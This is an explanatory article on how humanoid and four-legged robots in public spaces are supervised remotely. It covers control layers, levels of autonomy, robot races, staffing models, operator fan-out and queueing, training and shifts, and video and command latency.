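# Remote monitoring and intervention for humanoid and four-legged robots in public spaces

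## Robots on the street and the people who control them

A humanoid robot has legs, arms and a trunk in roughly human form, and most humanoids must balance actively to stay upright. A quadruped robot, commonly known as a robot dog, walks on four legs. Both now appear in public places, usually with a person who can take control, either nearby or from a distance. Remote monitoring means watching such a robot through a communication link. Intervention is any human action that changes what the robot does, from a short pause to a full takeover.

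Global Times (2026) reported that Chinese factories produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and that an industry ministry official expected more than 100,000 for the full year. Only part of that output reaches the street. According to Xinhua's *人形机器人与传统机器人的最大区别是什么？* (2026), an explainer based on the views of roboticist Wei Hongxing, most mass-produced humanoids still go to research, teaching and exhibitions.

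Robots have varied uses in public spaces. A traffic robot made its debut at a Beijing half-marathon in April 2026, directing runners, and the authorities plan to introduce such robots gradually into city management, according to ABC Color's *Robots humanoides rebajan casi dos horas tiempo del año pasado* (2026). Police forces and housing estates use robots for patrols, and in Warsaw a humanoid chased wild boar. At the Asian Games in Hangzhou, a robot dog carried discuses and javelins across the field, according to *New Creature of Embodied AI*, the Chinese maker Unitree's page for its Go2 quadruped. The American maker Boston Dynamics markets its own quadruped for inspection, research and hazardous response, and offers to support customers who run it "from six feet or six hundred miles away", according to its product page, *Spot*.

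### The machines

The figures in the table below come mainly from manufacturers' specifications. Unitree publishes most of the figures for the G1, a small humanoid, and its *G1 Brochure* (2025) adds the robot's speed. Unitree states no speed for the full-size H2 Plus, so the table also includes the older H1, which Unitree rates at 3.3 metres per second. The figures for Spot come from Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications*, and the weight and dimensions of the Go2 come from *Unitree Go2*, a page on the repair site iFixit. LiDAR is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

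| Machine | Size when standing | Weight | Speed | Sensors | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1, small humanoid | 132 cm tall | about 35 kg | 2 m/s | depth camera, 3D LiDAR | about 2 h |
| H2 Plus, full-size humanoid | 182 cm tall | about 70 kg | none stated | wide-angle stereo camera | about 3 h |
| H1, older full-size humanoid | about 180 cm tall | about 47 kg | 3.3 m/s | depth camera, 3D LiDAR | 864 Wh battery |
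| Spot, quadruped | 110 cm long, 61 cm high | 33.8 kg | 1.6 m/s | five stereo camera pairs | about 90 min, or 60 when powering payloads |
| Go2, small quadruped | 70 cm long, 40 cm high | 15 kg | about 5 m/s in the laboratory | LiDAR, camera | about 2–4 h |

Some of these figures affect how safely and how long a robot can work on a pavement. The H2 Plus weighs as much as a grown man, so it could injure someone if it fell. Spot's depth cameras have gaps near the hips and a range of about two metres, which the robot covers in 1.25 seconds at top speed. The H2 Plus's head camera has a horizontal field of view of about 140 degrees, so it can't see behind the robot unless the head turns. Running times are also uncertain. iFixit gives the Go2 one to two hours, half of what Unitree claims, and on either figure a long patrol needs a plan for changing batteries.

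Unitree asks buyers of the G1 and the H2 Plus to keep "a sufficient safe distance" between the robot and people but does not specify how far that is. Whoever takes the robot into a street has to determine the distance and keep strangers at least that far away.

### Two layers of control

Onboard software keeps a walking robot balanced and places its feet, regardless of who controls the robot, so nobody has to move the legs individually. Chinese roboticists call this layer the "cerebellum" and the layer above it the "brain". According to Xinhua, the brain interprets the task, perceives the surroundings and decides what to do, such as carrying a box to a shelf. The cerebellum turns that decision into coordinated movements of all the joints and continually corrects them using sensor feedback.

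A person with a handheld controller does the work of the upper layer. Pushing the stick sends the command "forward", and the onboard software works out the next footfall, shifts the weight and corrects for a loose paving stone. In a toy car, by contrast, the signal drives the motors directly. Xinhua compares controlling the robot to riding a horse: the rider signals it to run or stop, and the horse controls its own legs. Huxiu's *扔掉遥控器，是具身智能的终极关卡* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business site, gives the practical reason for the split: no human hand is quick enough to control several dozen joints at once.

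A remote-controlled humanoid is therefore still partly autonomous, because its own software controls its balance and gait. A humanoid described as autonomous runs the same kind of software, but takes commands such as "forward" and "stop" from a planning program instead of a person. The source of the commands can change in the middle of a walk.

One consequence is that the operator does not choose the robot's posture or gait. Tien Kung Omni, a humanoid from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, won a 400-metre race in August 2026 with its arms held up near its face, which viewers took for shyness. The engineers had designed a human arm swing. One of them explained in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that training in simulation had instead produced a gait that spared the shoulder joints, because fast arm swings overheat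 them. The sweep of the arms matters much more beside a pedestrian than on an empty track, and a controller with "forward" and "stop" commands gives the operator no way to narrow it.

"Stop" is also only a command to the lower layer, which must then shed the robot's momentum without toppling it.

### From teleoperation to supervised autonomy

Between full human control and none lies a range, and three terms mark it out.

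Teleoperation is continuous control by a human, who decides where the robot goes or how it moves. The control can be coarse, as with a control stick and the command "forward", or detailed. In the free-fighting contest at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, teams could have the robot copy the movements of a person in a motion-capture suit, according to Beijing Daily's *世界人形机器人运动会｜机器人自由搏击高度还原真人规则* (2026).

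In remote assistance, the robot controls its own movement, and a human answers a question or approves a plan. For example, a delivery robot might stop at roadworks and send the operator a picture with a proposed detour. The operator approves or rejects the detour without steering the robot.

Supervised autonomy takes less human effort, at least while things go well, because the robot acts by itself while a person watches and may step in. The 2026 Beijing half-marathon used roughly this arrangement for robots that navigated on their own. According to Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc*, a human could intervene only with a referee's confirmation, and only to change a battery, bring in a reserve robot, or help a robot that could not recover from a fall.

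A robot may operate under all of these types of control in a single outing. It can walk a mapped path by itself, request help at a blocked gate and be steered by a person through a crowd, so one label for the whole deployment gives little information about who was in control at a given moment.

Huxiu describes an industry scale of five grades, L1 to L5, which He Xiaopeng of the carmaker XPeng borrowed from self-driving cars. At L1 an operator controls every action; around L2 and L3 the operator gives a task and the robot carries it out; at L5 a spoken request is enough. Huxiu places most humanoids on the market in early L2. The scale is rough, and it measures only how much a human has to specify. It omits what matters most on a street, which is whether anyone is watching the robot or able to stop it. Huxiu also warns that many robots sold as autonomous follow preset scripts. A robot performing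 a scripted dance needs no operator, but it does not react if a child walks into it.

### What the races showed

Public races show most clearly how quickly the upper layer of control has moved from people to software. At the first Beijing robot half-marathon, in April 2025, operators had to guide the robots for the whole distance, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). Huxiu reported that up to three engineers ran with each robot. Six of the 20 teams finished. The winner, X-Humanoid's Tien Kung Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds.

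A year later, more than 100 teams took part in the Beijing half marathon, and close to 40 per cent of the robots navigated autonomously. Xinhua's *Humanoid robots shatter human record, showcase autonomy at Beijing half marathon* (2026) attributes that share to a new rule that multiplied the time of every remote-controlled robot by 1.2. A remote-controlled robot from the electronics company Honor finished first in 48:19, with its operator following in a golf cart. The penalty raised its time to almost 58 minutes, so an autonomous Honor robot won with 50:26.

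In actual running time, the fastest remote-controlled robot still beat the fastest autonomous one by about two minutes. It is more significant that the autonomous robot came this close, averaging about seven metres per second over 21 kilometres. In WAM's *百余台机器人同跑半马 “闪电”超越人类纪录* (2026), an official of the Chinese Institute of Electronics described the factor of 1.2 as a way to encourage work on autonomous navigation, and it does not measure a difference in skill.

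Reports conflict on whether the winning robot finished without human help. ABC Color reported that the remote-controlled leader fell about 100 metres from the finish. ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) reported that the winning robot hit a barricade, fell, and finished after staff adjusted it. Both robots were called "Lightning", so one of the reports may have confused them. If ECNS is right, the winning autonomous run included a human intervention in its last stretch.

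The World Humanoid Robot Games, held in a Beijing skating hall in August 2026, also favoured autonomy over remote control. Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026) reports that 666 teams entered 2,056 robots in 51 events, and that the best 100-metre time was 8.64 seconds, down from 21.50 the year before. In the contests modelled on real jobs, autonomous tasks had a weight of 1 and teleoperated tasks 0.5, according to Global Times' *The 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games to start in Beijing in August*. Huxiu counted 23 of the 30 competitive events as fully autonomous. That figure is safer than the second Global Times report's claim that every track and competitive event except the hurdles was fully autonomous, because free-fighting teams could still choose remote control.

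Even "fully autonomous" runs needed a person to start and stop the robot. According to The Beijing News' *机器人如何完成一场自主奔跑？* (2026), an operator, not the robot, responded to the starting gun by giving the command to run, so a false start was the operator's mistake. At the finish, officials prompted operators over an intercom to stop their robots remotely.

### What a race course leaves out

Much of the safety of these runs came from measures outside the robots. The half-marathon organisers used barriers to keep the robots on a separate track from the human runners, and started the robots 30 seconds apart. Tiền Phong reports a minimum gap of five metres between robots. China Review News Agency's *新“機器人”輩出！中國人形機器人產業加速跑* (2026) carried a state-television report that emphasised a park section where people, robots and animals appeared in one picture, though this does not mean they shared a path.

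The relay at the games suggests the risk of collisions without the separation. A member of the winning team, the only team to finish the race, told Global Times that large humanoids following preset paths at speed could easily collide at the baton exchange on the 2.1-metre-wide track.

The robots at the 2026 games could also locate themselves to within centimetres. They carried LiDAR on their heads and matched its readings to a three-dimensional map of the hall that the teams had built beforehand. In 2025, most autonomous runners had followed the white lines with a camera and often strayed. An operating company can map a street too, but a van parked on the pavement or new scaffolding can make the map out of date by the next morning.

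The organisers put foam crash mats at the end of the 100-metre track because a robot at sprinting speed cannot stop at the finish line even if its operator reacts at once, The Beijing News reported. Street robots are easier to stop because they move far more slowly, but they have no mats and could hit a person.

*2056台机器人同场竞技 人形机器人赛场开始“上难度* (张, 2026) described a dedicated 5G and Wi-Fi network for the games and a platform that tracked joint temperature, battery charge and movement in real time and gave early warning of faults. A remote operator in a city normally has to rely on whatever coverage is available on the street.

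Robots may struggle most in unfamiliar places. According to Huxiu, robots that succeed almost every time in a setting they have trained for do much worse in a new one. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, has proposed a "double 80 per cent" standard for general-purpose robots, under which they should complete about 80 per cent of their tasks in 80 per cent of unfamiliar settings, following spoken or written instructions. He expects the breakthrough in two to three years at best and five to ten at worst. A robot that met this standard would still fail at about one task in five, so on a public street someone would have to be available to help.

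### Who is involved

The maker designs and builds the robot and states its limits. The software supplier writes some or all of the programs that run on it, and is often not the maker. Many teams in the 2026 half-marathon ran their own software on a few standard robot bodies, and Xinhua judged that the real contest was in the software. Unitree sells the G1 in a basic version and an EDU version that lets the buyer develop more software. A buyer who does so also becomes a software supplier, perhaps without realizing it.

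The operating company is the firm, authority or person that puts the robot in a public place and is in charge of its use. It may own or rent the robot, and it may employ the robot's supervisors or hire them from the maker.

A remote operator watches or controls the robot from a distance through a communication link. An attendant walks with the robot or stands near it and can stop it on the spot. In the 2025 races, one person often did both jobs, running behind the robot with a controller. By 2026, the fastest robots had outrun their engineers, who followed in carts, and at the games the operators could no longer keep up at all. A small quadruped that reaches five metres per second could also outrun many attendants.

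Bystanders are everyone else within reach of the robot, such as pedestrians, children, cyclists and people walking dogs. They have no training, have not agreed to anything, and may not know that anyone is controlling the robot, let alone whom to call.

Official texts do not always make these distinctions so precisely. China's industry ministry has proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids that would define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers, Global Times reported. "Operators" here could mean the company that runs the service or the employee who holds the controller. After an accident, their interests may well conflict, because the company decided how many robots to assign to the employee and what quality of video to provide.

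## Choosing a supervision arrangement and staffing it

An operating company has to decide where to place the person who can step in and how many robots that person covers. The four possible arrangements are an attendant with a handset, one remote operator per robot, remote assistance on request, and a control room where staff watch a fleet. Moving the person further away usually saves labour, but help takes longer to arrive.

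### Four arrangements

An attendant who walks beside the robot sees things its cameras may miss, such as a cyclist coming from behind. The attendant can stop the robot, ask people to step back and pick up a small robot after a fall. This takes at least one hour of staff time for every hour the robot is out. The arrangement fails when the robot outpaces the attendant or curious passers-by distract the attendant. In a dense crowd, one person can hardly steer and guard at the same time, so the company should send two. An attendant is the right choice for a new route, for places with many children, and for any legged robot that could fall on someone. Serve Robotics, an American maker of wheeled delivery robots, used to send "followers" behind its robots for safety. It later announced that it would stop using them in certain mapped areas, according to CRETech's *Serve Robotics’ new autonomous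 sidewalk delivery robots don’t require human assist*.

Assigning one remote operator to each robot takes about as much labour as supervising it on site, but nobody has to travel. The operator chooses the route and can keep the robot out of a crowd or turn it back at a flooded underpass. Coco Robotics has had people pilot its delivery robots with Xbox controllers, according to Sherwood News. Attack of the Fanboy's *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?* reports that the San Francisco startup Tau Robotics rents out humanoid cleaners whose supervisors see through the robots' cameras with virtual-reality goggles.

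One-to-one control works only while every part of the chain works. During a reporter's first booking with Tau, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. A founder blamed heat, which had shut down the pilot's equipment, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). Tau lost only the fee for a visit, but the same stall halfway across a road would be dangerous. One-to-one control suits quiet routes that the robot cannot yet navigate alone, places too hazardous for an attendant, and short, planned outings. Employees of 1X, which makes the household humanoid NEO, take over only in sessions that the customer schedules, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, so the company needs operators only for those hours.

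Remote assistance on request is the usual method for self-driving vehicles. In early 2026 seven companies, including the driverless-lorry firm Aurora (2026), described their methods in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. At the robotaxi firm Motional, after a remote agent approves a car's plan or suggests another path, the car checks its surroundings again and moves only if the way is clear.

Remote assistance can free a stuck robot and takes only minutes of labour per robot, but it doesn't help with hazards the robot fails to recognise, because the robot won't request help. The human can also give a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says federal investigators found that a Waymo robotaxi illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. All seven companies in the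 report had claimed that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. Remote assistance is suitable only for a robot that can stop safely by itself and has shown that it reliably recognises when it needs help.

Staff in a control room watch the whole fleet on screens and can catch problems that build up slowly, such as a draining battery, an overheating joint or a street festival on tomorrow's route. The labour cost per robot is low, but the fixed cost is high, because someone has to be on duty whenever a robot is out and a second site has to take over if the first loses power. The arrangement fails when the staff stop paying attention or when one event stops many robots at once. It suits a large fleet with field staff close enough to reach any robot quickly, and it works best as an addition to onboard safeguards and remote assistance.

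### Fan-out and the queue

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise without letting any of them wait too long. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimated it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can leave a robot alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. Olsen and Goodrich call the second quantity "interaction effort", because thinking usually takes up more of it than working the controls. One robot occupies IT/(IT + NT) of the operator's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

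FO = (IT + NT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

The 1 stands for the robot the operator is helping, and NT/IT for the number of robots that can carry on alone in the meantime. A robot that needs continuous steering has a neglect time near zero, so its fan-out is about one.

Suppose that ten robots each need one minute of help every 20 minutes on average. NT is 20 and IT is 1, so the fan-out is 21, well above ten. But the formula works only if the robots need help at different times, and in practice two of them may need it in the same minute.

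The simplest queueing model, M/M/1, can be used to estimate how long robots wait for an operator. It assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, and that the times between requests and the handling times follow exponential distributions. One operator answers requests in order of arrival, and no robot withdraws its request. If ten robots together send an average of 0.5 requests a minute and the operator can handle an average of one a minute, the operator is busy half the time and half of all requests have to wait. The mean wait, including requests answered immediately, is 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 minute. The share of requests that wait longer than t minutes is 0.5 × e^(−0.5t), or about 39 per cent for 30 seconds.

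The model slightly overestimates waiting, because a robot that is already waiting does not send further requests. With that correction, about 42 per cent of requests wait, the mean wait is 39 seconds, and 30 per cent wait more than half a minute. More seriously, the model underestimates waiting by assuming that requests are independent. On a street they often are not, since a cloudburst or a network fault can stop half the fleet at once. Crandall and Cummings (2007) also assumed independent tasks in their work on teams of one human and several robots.

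Waits grow quickly as the company adds robots. With 15 robots, the simple model gives a mean wait of three minutes and the corrected one nearly a minute and a half, although the fan-out is still 21. Pooling operators shortens waits considerably. If two operators share 20 robots, each still covers ten on average, but in the simple model only a third of requests wait, and the mean wait falls to 20 seconds. The company can also limit the load. The robotaxi firm Zoox tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are and can call in more of them, move work to another centre or make fewer vehicles available.

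Fan-out has further limits that the formula does not show. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time and so raises fan-out, even though the robot gets less done. Operators who distrust a robot also step in sooner than necessary.

A humanoid walking at two metres per second covers 60 metres in half a minute. No one should therefore rely on a remote operator with a queue of requests to prevent a collision, a fall, a step into traffic or a hand caught in a joint, or to react when a child or a dog runs up to the robot. Only the robot's own software or an attendant can act quickly enough. Requests for help with a closed gate, a blocked pavement or a doubtful detour can go into the queue, provided that the robot waits where it endangers nobody.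 Waymo likewise told the senator that remote assistance for its cars is not designed for real-time collision avoidance.

### Tests with one person and many robots

The largest numbers of robots per supervisor come from a military programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied field exercises that DARPA, the US defence research agency, held at army urban training sites. A single commander directed a mixed swarm of ground and aerial vehicles, which grew over successive multi-day exercises to more than 100. According to Oregon State University, commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, and in the final exercise body sensors fed an algorithm that estimated workload. IEEE Spectrum reported that commanders were overloaded only 3 per cent of the time in one particularly hard exercise.

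That result is impressive for a training site but less reassuring for a street. Adams told Oregon State University that the workload estimate frequently crossed the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time. Three per cent of an eight-hour shift is about 14 minutes. The commanders still completed their missions, but a pedestrian facing a robot that can't handle a situation may need an answer during those minutes.

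The figure of one person per 100 robots also excludes the people who work with that person. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another team in the programme, describes five roles in running that team's swarm. A commander followed the overall situation, and an operator turned the plan into tactics. A "health engineer" monitored the network and the individual machines, while a field operations officer and support staff worked on the ground. A city operator should count all of these roles when comparing suppliers' offers.

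DARPA's underground robot contest allowed each team one human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) reports that its team had planned for very little human involvement, but at the first field event the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes misidentified objects or reported them in the wrong place. The supervisor's workload then rose substantially as the fleet grew, until changes to the interface reduced it.

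Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how a change in the number of robots affects the person watching them. Across two online studies, 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. Adding or removing two drones hardly affected accuracy, but after a small reduction, workload ratings still reflected the larger swarm. Accuracy dropped when the swarm grew by eight at once.

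The clips were far too short to show what happens over a shift, and spotting a missing dot differs from judging a street scene. Still, the result is a reason to hand over robots gradually when a colleague goes on a break. The paper also describes setting one manageable swarm size for all work as impractical, because the limit depends on the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour.

### What companies disclose

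Waymo provides the clearest staffing numbers. As of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles providing over 400,000 rides a week (Waymo, 2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent, or 34 rides for each hour an agent is on duty.

Neither figure shows how many cars an agent can supervise. Waymo's agents answer a request, usually within seconds, and then return to a common pool; they do not watch vehicles. The fleet also includes cars that are parked or charging. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey in a letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies, but it withheld the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential. All seven companies refused to disclose how often humans intervene, according to Markey's office. Without that rate, outsiders cannot calculate the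 fan-out or the likely wait.

Pavement-delivery firms disclose even less. Sherwood News reports Serve's estimate that its robots can navigate more than 80 per cent of their environment autonomously, with remote supervisors stepping in at a blocked path or a construction site. BTW Media found that Serve publishes neither how often its deliveries need remote help nor how many supervisors it has per active robot. Jones (2026) reported in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* that Coco has announced a model that works without remote drivers and may also use streets and cycle lanes, at up to 13 miles per hour. That is the company's description, not a measured result.

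An operating company therefore has to obtain its own figures. It can run the robot with an attendant on the intended route for a few weeks and record the time between interventions and the length of each one. Olsen and Goodrich propose sending a robot from random starting points towards random goals and measuring how long it runs before it stops making progress. The trial should include rain, darkness and the end of the school day, because averages from quiet mornings overestimate the fan-out.

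### What does not carry over from wheels to legs

A robotaxi can pull over and wait if no remote operator responds. Aurora requires its lorries to remain just as safe if a remote specialist fails to respond for any reason. A humanoid has to keep its balance while it stands and waits, so it can fall before anyone responds. A quadruped can usually lie down, so in this respect it is more like a wheeled robot.

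Getting up is also a hazard. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that a heavy humanoid may thrash around and hit anyone nearby as it tries to stand, Attack of the Fanboy reports, citing CBS News. A remote operator should not order a fallen robot to stand until someone has confirmed that the area is clear, and the robot's own cameras may be facing the ground. Cars don't have this problem, and Tesla's remote operators can take over a robotaxi as a last resort and move it at up to 10 miles per hour, which is enough to clear a junction. Somebody may have to come and lift a humanoid that is lying across a cycle lane.

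Legged robots also need more staff on site. If ten humanoids each run for two hours on a battery, staff have to change five batteries an hour, or the robots have to walk back to a charger. The fan-out formula includes neither task. Neglect time also depends on the terrain. Tau's chief executive said that his robots cannot walk upstairs without direction, so each robot on stairs needs one person's full attention. A staffing ratio from a wheeled fleet is therefore a poor guide for a legged one, even if both firms describe their robots as autonomous.

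### Training, shifts and attention

The training that the vehicle companies describe in their letters is a useful model. Motional trains each agent for about 60 days, in the classroom, on a closed course and then on the job with an instructor watching. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, trainees start with simulations, then move to live vehicles on private roads and finally on public ones. Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request, has them practise with recordings of real events, and recertifies them every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses the certification immediately and has to retrain. Operators of walking robots would also need to practise handling falls and recovery, and talking to frightened bystanders through a loudspeaker.

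Working hours vary widely:

| Company | Working time | Breaks and rest |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts | three or four working days a week; lunch and other breaks away from the desk |
| Tesla | typically 7.5 hours in the seat | two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch; at most five days in a row |
| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch |
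| Waymo | nine-hour shifts, including nights | agents can log out when tired, and the system reassigns their requests |

These rules determine how many people a control room has to employ. A seat staffed day and night requires 168 hours of work a week. Aurora's shifts average 42 hours a week, so the seat needs four people before allowing for breaks, holidays and sickness. With May Mobility's active hours over a five-day week, it needs five. Longer shifts save a salary, but the person in charge is tired by the end of the night.

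Besides getting tired, people who watch an uneventful screen for a long time notice less and less, which psychologists call vigilance loss. The fan-out formula doesn't account for this, because it includes the time operators spend helping robots but not the time they spend watching them. Hunt and colleagues note that too little work may harm vigilance, just as too much can impair performance. A company could therefore keep its operators' workload well below their limit and still get poor supervision.

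Waymo's agents respond only when a car requests help, so they don't have to stay attentive through quiet hours. The drawback is that nobody is watching when a car makes an error it doesn't detect. The underground robots' false reports show why that matters, and Olsen and Goodrich observed that users often saw a robot wandering into a dead end before the robot detected a problem. Someone should watch a legged robot among pedestrians until its record shows that it recognises its own difficulties. The company should give that person no other duties and rotate staff frequently. May Mobility's ten-minute break after 75 minutes is a reasonable starting point, although it published no measurements to show that attention lasts that long.

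### Operators abroad and their conditions

A company can hire remote staff in another country. Of the seven vehicle companies, only Waymo does this, and about half of its agents work in two cities in the Philippines. They work through contractors under Waymo's supervision. They need a Philippine driving licence and good English, and they learn local US road rules. Waymo reserves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions and dealing with the police, for a senior team in the United States.

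The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that these agents lack US driving licences, that foreign law may govern the data they handle, and that their connections are slower. The licence matters less for a robot on a pavement than for a car, but local knowledge still matters because the operator may have to calm a bystander in the local language or direct an ambulance to the right entrance. A workable rule, based on Waymo's division of labour, would be to let staff abroad answer routine requests while someone in the same city handles anything involving an injured person or the police.

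Little is known about how operators experience the job, because most of the information comes from their employers. May Mobility records its agents' screens throughout the shift. Waymo assesses agents on correctness and handling time, which may tempt them to approve a plan too quickly. It also tests 45 per cent of them for drugs and alcohol every three months. Aurora offers its specialists bonuses and company shares, but Waymo's letter does not state what the contractors in the Philippines pay their staff.

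There is even less information about people who control humanoids. A Tau customer said in a video that the operator could work from home. An employer could hardly enforce bans on phones and distractions there, as Waymo and May Mobility do for their staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man in California who teleoperates humanoids to produce training data and can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. His job does not involve guarding the public, but a night shift watching one robot patrol an empty car park could be just as monotonous.

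## What the remote operator sees, and how late

Latency is the delay between an event at the robot and its appearance on the operator's screen, or between a command and its effect. Even an alert operator watching only one robot sees a slightly old picture, and the robot keeps walking while the picture is transmitted and the operator decides what to do. The distance it covers in that time determines which dangers the operator can deal with remotely.

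### From camera to command

Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van. The robot's camera captures a frame, onboard software compresses it, and a modem sends it over the mobile network. A computer at the control station decodes the frame and a monitor displays it. The operator notices the child, recognises the danger and sends a stop command back over the network to the robot's onboard software.

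Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured video and steering delays on a remotely steered car in Luxembourg. They placed a light in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the operator's monitor, and fixed motion sensors to both steering wheels. On commercial networks, the median video delay was 202 milliseconds with 4G and 190 with 5G. The car's wheel began to turn 318 milliseconds after the operator's with 4G and 311 with 5G. Together, the two delays came to about half a second, excluding the operator's reaction time, and 5G reduced that total by less than 20 milliseconds.

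The table breaks down the delay on 5G. The team could not directly measure the delays from the camera and the steering mechanism, so it estimated them by subtracting the other delays from the total.

| Step | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Camera captures the frame and passes it on | about 120 ms |
| Onboard computer processes the frame | about 39 ms |
| Network carries the video | about 15 ms |
| Control station processes the frame | about 10 ms |
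| Monitor displays it | about 8 ms |
| Operator notices, decides and acts | not measured |
| Operator's steering wheel registers the movement | about 5 ms |
| Computers at both ends process the command | about 20 ms |
| Network carries the command | about 10 ms |
| Car's steering carries it out | about 270 ms |

The network accounts for only about 25 of the 500 milliseconds of delay, so a faster camera would help more than a better mobile contract. The car was stationary in a car park during the test, so the test did not cover the problems of moving through a city.

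Other tests measured similar video delays. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), on an earlier test from the same laboratory, reports an average of 202 milliseconds over 100 readings, which ranged from about 150 to over 300. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports that most readings were between 150 and 160 milliseconds.

The figure for the car's steering does not apply to a walking robot, which has no steering column. *ExtremControl* (2026) describes a humanoid that copied a person's tracked movements with a total delay of 54 milliseconds. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) recommends measuring the time from the operator's input to the robot's movement, because computing time alone leaves out much of the delay.

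A buyer should ask what a supplier's latency figure covers, because a figure for commands may leave out the video delay. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence for Navigation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a command and its acknowledgement took a median of 9 milliseconds. The researchers did not measure the delay from camera to display, but the video ran at 15 frames a second, so the gap between frames alone was about 67 milliseconds.

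### When the picture falls behind

Average delays don't show how long the worst delays are. For *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025), Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues drove a test car around three loops in Minneapolis about 70 times while streaming its sensor data. Mobile carriers design their networks mainly for downloading, but a remotely supervised robot mostly uploads. On the network they studied most closely, downloads averaged 527 megabits per second and uploads averaged 78.

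With the raw feed from a single front camera, 29 per cent of frames took more than 100 milliseconds to reach the control station and be ready for display. Strong compression cut that share to about 0.5 per cent but somewhat reduced picture quality. With three cameras, between 4 and 13 per cent of frames were late, depending on the streaming software.

The late frames also came in clusters. When the upload rate collapsed, the delay rose from 0.1 seconds to 4 seconds, and such episodes could last more than half a minute. Delays also jumped when the car switched from one mobile cell to another. A walking robot changes cells less often than a car but takes longer to leave a spot with poor coverage.

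Commands are much smaller than video frames and took a median of 17 milliseconds. The operator's controls can therefore respond normally while the picture is four seconds old. The control station should display the age of the picture and sound an alarm when that age exceeds a set limit.

### How delay affects the operator

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten volunteers used a joystick to steer a simulated robot along a route. The researchers delayed the commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. As the delay grew, the volunteers drove more slowly but still strayed further from the route. Both effects first became statistically significant between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

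Brain recordings changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which the researchers associate with greater mental effort. They suggest a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, about where the brain signals levelled off. That is a weak basis for a safety limit, because the volunteers' accuracy had already suffered at 300 milliseconds. The volunteers were also few and young, and nobody could get hurt in the simulation.

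Another common rule of thumb is that performance starts to decline at 100 milliseconds of delay and becomes unacceptable beyond 500. Provost and colleagues support those figures with a 2002 paper on multiplayer games, which is weak evidence about operating a robot among pedestrians.

The harm from delay also depends on the task. In ten trials per task with *ExtremControl*, added delay reduced the humanoid's return rate in table tennis from 80 to 20 per cent. Stacking cubes only took longer, 10.1 seconds instead of 7.6, because the cubes stayed in place while the operator caught up. Over a slow link, an operator can likewise approve a detour around roadworks but cannot reliably steer a robot around a running dog.

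Lost messages can leave a robot acting on an outdated command. In the simulated trials in *TEAR* (2026), higher latency mainly made object-handling tasks take longer, while severe data loss also made more of them fail.

*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) reports on 25 trainees at Vay, a company whose staff drive cars remotely in Las Vegas. The trainees drove a total of 14,292 kilometres on real streets, always with a safety driver in the car. The safety drivers took over 183 times because of a trainee's error, or about once every 78 kilometres. Problems such as braking late for traffic signs were most frequent in a trainee's first 200 kilometres.

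Training clearly matters, but the study had no comparison group learning the same routes from inside a car, so it can't show how many errors the delay caused. Hans works for Vay, which drove only in daylight and without rain.

### Distance travelled before a stop command takes effect

The distance a robot covers between an event and the start of its response to a stop command is

d = v × (video delay + reaction time + command delay)

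where v is the robot's speed. The table assumes a reaction time of 1.0 second and a command delay of 0.1 seconds. It compares a normal video delay of 0.3 seconds with the 4 seconds that occurred in Minneapolis.

| Robot's speed | Distance with 0.3 s video delay | Distance with 4 s video delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.7 m | 2.6 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.4 m | 5.1 m |
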